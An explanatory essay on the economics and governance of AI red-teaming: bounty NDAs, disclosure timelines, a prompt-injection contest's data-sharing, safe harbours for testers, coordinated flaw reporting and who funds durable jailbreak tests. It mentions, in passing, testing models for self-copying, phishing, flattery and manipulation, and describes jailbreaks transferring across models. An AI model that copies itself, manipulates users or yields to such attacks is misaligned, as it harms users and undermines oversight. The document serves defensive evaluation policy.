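Anthropic and OpenAI both require people in their private biology programmes to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). According to the terms quoted by Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic's NDA covers "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" unless the company consents to disclosure, and OpenAI's covers all prompts, model outputs, findings and communications.

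There are good reasons to keep some findings secret. If a tester publishes a working jailbreak before the developer has blocked it, anyone can use it. In biology, the model's answers may stay dangerous long after the developer blocks the jailbreak, because people could still use them to make a weapon.

These reasons do not justify keeping a resolved jailbreak's general method secret forever, which is the part most likely to help other people write tests. The agreements also leave unclear whether a tester may tell a second developer that the same attack works on its model. The terms therefore put the tightest limits on reusing the attacks that work on the most models.

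Some skilled testers may refuse to sign confidentiality terms. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bounty and sees no reason for researchers to accept such terms just to report a company's mistakes to it, particularly if it may not pay them. Commenters on Hacker News complained that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 biology bounty silenced participants and gave them no recourse if the company rejected their work. A few comments are not enough to tell how many good testers stayed away, but there is a real risk that someone will spend 20 days on a general method, win nothing, and be unable to publish it to build a reputation.

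Anthropic's newer programme for cyberattack jailbreaks of Fable 5 has much more open terms. Anyone can submit without an NDA, publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report the same jailbreak to other companies. But it pays nothing, so testers who want Anthropic to pay them for a jailbreak have to accept secrecy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest a narrower NDA for paid programmes. Testers would keep harmful outputs and full prompts secret, but they could give a general description after a fix or an agreed period, and could notify governments and other affected developers.

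Secrecy can also remove evidence that the public would otherwise have seen. Rethink Priorities warns that people who now post jailbreaks on social media might sell them to a bounty programme instead. It recommends that organisers publish submissions by default and publicly explain any decision to withhold one as too dangerous.

### Between secrecy and publication

The usual compromise in software is for a researcher to report a flaw privately and publish it after a fixed period, traditionally 90 days. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts that period to 30 days for serious software flaws and 45 for others. According to Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, the change takes effect in 2027, and Anthropic made it because AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same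 flaw. If the chance of rediscovery were 20% a month, it would reach 49% after three months, and a long silence would mostly protect attackers who already knew about the flaw.

The same reasoning applies to jailbreaks, but a fixed deadline suits them less because a developer may have no complete repair to offer. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, handles this in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* by separating two kinds of finding. It treats universal jailbreaks much like software flaws and generally publishes within 60 days of telling the developer. For problems such as flattery or manipulation, it decides case by case whether to give the developer any advance notice, partly because public knowledge may help people choose a safer product and give attackers little. It may also hold back some attack prompts to check later whether a repair worked. A buyer of durable tests could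 likewise publish the finding and a few examples and keep the rest as a held-out set.

Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection contest combined several compromises. Dziemian and colleagues describe who receives what.

| Recipient | What it receives |
|---|---|
| The public | The scenarios, the judging software and 95 attacks on Qwen3 |
| Each partner developer | All attack data on its own models and on models with downloadable weights |
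| The UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI | All the contest data |
| Others, on request | An evaluation on the full benchmark |

The public attacks fail on stronger models, so releasing them does little harm, but they also make a poor durable test. Releasing them still does some harm because nobody can recall the copies of Qwen3 that people have already downloaded. The attacks remain useful for checking that the software works and for studying how injections are built.

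The terms for developers have a similar drawback. Attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 transferred best, so OpenAI or Meta would learn a lot from them. On a literal reading of the terms, Anthropic and the two institutes receive those attacks, but another developer receives them only if someone also tried them on its models. As a result, each company mostly learns about failures it could have paid to find itself. Developers still have good reason to insist on this restriction, since a rival or a leak could expose their customers.

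The institutes can compare attacks across companies and could warn a developer about an attack found in a competitor's data. CAISI describes a more modest use, which is to improve its own security tests and advise on the design of later contests.

Evaluation on request works like a private leaderboard, where developers submit a model and receive a score without seeing the questions. This keeps developers from training on the attacks and lets newcomers compare themselves with the leaders. It is less helpful for repairs, because an engineer can't tell from a score of 5% what went wrong. The organiser could return a few failed examples with each score and replace them before the next round. It would also have to limit how often a developer could submit, or the developer could adjust its model until the score improved.

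Developers share some material directly with each other. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, according to the forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. Its *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, and that the forum has used the agreement to develop datasets for evaluating responses to risky questions in biology and cybersecurity. The forum also plans to try sharing with companies that are not members. The update gives no figures, so outsiders cannot tell whether members share their most embarrassing failures or only those they have already fixed.

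### Legal protection for outside testers

People who test models without an invitation are also constrained by developers' terms of service, which generally forbid attempts to get harmful answers, whatever the purpose. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research. Replacing an account could cost hundreds of dollars. They also describe researchers choosing safer topics or sharing results only with friends. These examples come from the team's own contacts, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

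Account suspensions are particularly bad for durable work. Someone with one clever prompt may finish testing it before the developer notices, but a test generator sends hundreds of forbidden requests and has to run again on every new model. If each day of testing carried a 2% risk of suspension, a 20-day project would have a 33% chance of losing its account before it finished.

Longpre and colleagues propose two commitments by developers. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer promises not to sue people who test in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. The developer also treats their work as authorised under US computer-crime law, waives conflicting terms of service, and makes their good faith known if someone else sues them. In return, testers report problems promptly, leave other people's data alone and keep details confidential for an agreed time. Under a technical safe harbour,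 the developer makes reasonable efforts not to penalise testers' accounts and offers an appeal when it does.

Criminals might call themselves researchers to benefit from these promises. The legal promise would give them little, because it depends on how a person behaved and doesn't change criminal law. The technical promise is harder to keep, because both groups send the same forbidden requests. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities or nonprofits approve researchers and take responsibility for any misuse through the researchers' accounts, or having independent reviewers hear appeals after a suspension. Approval in advance suits long projects better, because even a successful appeal may come too late to finish one.

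The 2024 proposal says a company should not have sole discretion to decide whether a tester acted in good faith, and it criticises Meta and Anthropic for reserving that power. A version of the bounty policy that Anthropic posted on HackerOne keeps "final and sole discretion". It also excludes jailbreaks from that bounty, with a request to report them by email instead.

Other companies have offered partial protection. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after seeing a draft of the 2024 proposal, though Longpre and colleagues found its scope unclear. In January 2026, HackerOne introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). Adopters promise not to take legal action, to grant limited exemptions from their terms and to support testers whom others sue over authorised work. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry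 framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that adopters can display a banner on their profiles, and that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic responded to CyberScoop's questions. The protection covers only systems that the adopter owns or controls, so someone who tests an attack on five companies' models needs all five to adopt it.

New laws may not fill the gap. Disclose.io, which campaigns for such protections, examined ten US state bills on advanced AI in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) and found that none contained a safe harbour for people who use AI in security research. Testers do have some bargaining power, since Transluce may refuse to give advance notice to a developer that offers no safe harbour or has a record of retaliation.

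### One report for many models

A year after the safe-harbour paper, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025), a paper by 34 authors, proposed a common system for reporting flaws. Each report would identify the system, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and name the policy the flaw violates. For bad outputs, it would also state how often they occur. A coordination centre would then send the report to every affected company. Requiring the frequency is a small step from a single prompt towards a test, because the tester has to run the attack many times on a defined set of requests.

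Part of this now exists in FLARE-AI, which Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) introduced in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. It has six required questions and up to 30 in all. They estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more. FLARE-AI prepares a single report for all of them, but at its launch in July 2026 it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few. Reports can go to the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled software flaws since 1988. The center's experts review a report and arrange disclosure with the affected companies if they think it warranted, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms*.

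Paying for shared reports would give testers a reason to try an attack on other developers' models. Suppose a tester has a working jailbreak for one model and could spend two days trying it on models from four other developers. If only the first developer pays, those two days earn nothing, and an NDA may forbid the tester from using the results. If the coordination centre paid $1,000 for each further developer affected, and the tester expected the attack to work on half of them, the two days would earn $2,000 on average. That is $1,000 a day, four times the $250 used in earlier examples. The centre should pay by developer rather than by model, since models from one company tend to fail in similar ways.

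Sharing reports also spreads mistakes and secrets further. If 12 companies each spend $100 checking a worthless report, they waste $1,200 in total, so the centre needs to check reports before sending them out. And if each company has a 2% chance of leaking a report before everyone has fixed the problem, the chance of at least one leak is about 22%. The centre could send the full attack only to companies whose models it had found to be vulnerable, and a general description to the rest.

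FLARE-AI is a reporting tool, so the money would have to come from elsewhere. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearinghouse with a bounty that participating developers fund. It would grade reports on one published scale, notify affected companies and governments together, and help testers publish once the agreed period ended. It would also publish how long each developer took to fix problems, which would give slow developers a reason to act faster.

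### Who could pay

| Payer | What it gains | Access it can offer | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | A safer product | Unreleased models, and versions without filters | It judges findings about itself and has little reason to share them |
| Pool of developers | A test for a fraction of its cost | The same, if members cooperate | Members may wait for others to pay, or prefer tests that flatter them all |
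| Government institute | Public safety and better oversight | Early access where developers agree | Its budget and freedom to publish depend on the government |
| Philanthropic fund | Public safety | Usually what any customer has | Developers can refuse to cooperate, and grants end |

Developers and institutes have already paid jointly for contests. If the AI Security Institute and the four developers that helped design the injection scenarios had split the $40,000 prize pool equally, each would have paid $8,000, before staff and computing costs. Free-riding is a minor problem at that price, but it would matter more for a permanent fund that maintained tests for years, because a member could leave after receiving the first results.

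Public money solves the free-rider problem more directly, because taxpayers in general benefit from safer models. A government can also gain access that developers would refuse to others. But its priorities can change quickly. After an executive order in June 2026, the US government told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of models, while the UK institute kept publishing its own. If only one institute holds a test, everyone else could lose access to it for reasons unrelated to the test's quality.

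Rethink Priorities favoured an independent payer in 2023. Under its preferred design, an organisation such as ARC Evals, now called METR, would define dangerous abilities and publish thresholds for them. Anyone could win between $1,000 and $1 million by getting a publicly available model to cross a threshold it had not crossed in earlier tests. Easier thresholds with smaller prizes would help the organisers find promising testers. Rethink Priorities estimated that the contest would need $500,000 in prizes and four months of staff time, one for choosing the criteria and three for publicity and handling entries. It estimated that a simpler contest run by a developer would cost about $50,000 and take six weeks of work.

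Precise criteria should attract specialists, who can judge their chances before they start. But such criteria are difficult to write, and according to the study, poor ones would bring in neither talent nor useful examples. The budget also assumes that nobody wins the top prize. A single winner would cost twice the expected total, so the fund would need a large reserve.

Safety is a greater concern. A professional team can test whether a model copies itself or runs a phishing scam inside an isolated environment, but a bounty hunter might run the same test on the open internet. Hunters could also spread dangerous techniques. Rethink Priorities therefore recommended running trials with an annual safety review and stopping them if models became too dangerous for public testing. The case for caution is much stronger now that agents can carry out long tasks unaided. An organiser could reduce the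 risk by supplying an isolated environment and paying only for results obtained inside it.

The proposal pays for crossing a threshold, which is a one-off event. Once somebody has shown that a model can do something, a second demonstration adds little, and later models may cross the same threshold easily. To get durable results, a fund could keep part of each prize until the winner supplies a repeatable test. At the earlier break-even reward of $27,800, the $500,000 would buy about 18 general findings.

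### Independence against access

An independent funder can publish what it likes but may have less access. Rethink Priorities worried that offering a bounty on a company's models without the company's consent would look hostile and damage relations with developers, who could also ban the bounty hunters. It recommended asking developers to cooperate first, and going ahead without their cooperation only if they refused for reasons other than reasonable safety concerns.

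The injection contest benefited from suppliers' cooperation, because the organisers could ask them to turn off their usual filters. But Dziemian and colleagues disclose that Anthropic, whose model came first, had proposed the contest and commented on its design. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also co-wrote the paper. The organisers hid the models' names from contestants, which makes favouritism in the attacks unlikely, and the two government institutes commented on the scoring. Even with the names hidden, though, an organiser that depends on developers for access and money has a reason to avoid scenarios they would dislike.

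Privileged access can also stop an evaluator from following its own rules. Transluce acknowledges that a binding agreement with a developer may prevent it from following its disclosure policy. A good relationship with a developer also doesn't guarantee that the developer will act on findings. FAR.AI tests models for many developers before release. Gleave reports that these developers listen but dispute how serious the findings are, and that they alone decide when to update their safeguards.

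A tester can keep more freedom to share a test by building it before signing an NDA. The bookshop's tester could build the generator using only the assistant that customers see, and publish the method or license it to other shops. The shop could then hire the tester to run the generator on an unreleased version under an NDA that covers that version and its results, but not the generator. Some failures appear only with the filters off or with access to the model's internal workings, so tests for them can't be built this way. For those tests, the contract could name an institute that receives a copy at the start and may run it on other companies' models.

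Developers could pay for shared tests through a fund, contributing in proportion to their revenue. Contributions would be fixed for several years so that no company could punish an unwelcome result by withdrawing its money. An outside body would choose the testers, hold the secret part of each test and decide on payment. Developers would still control access to unreleased models, but they could no longer stop a test from running on the models they sell to the public.
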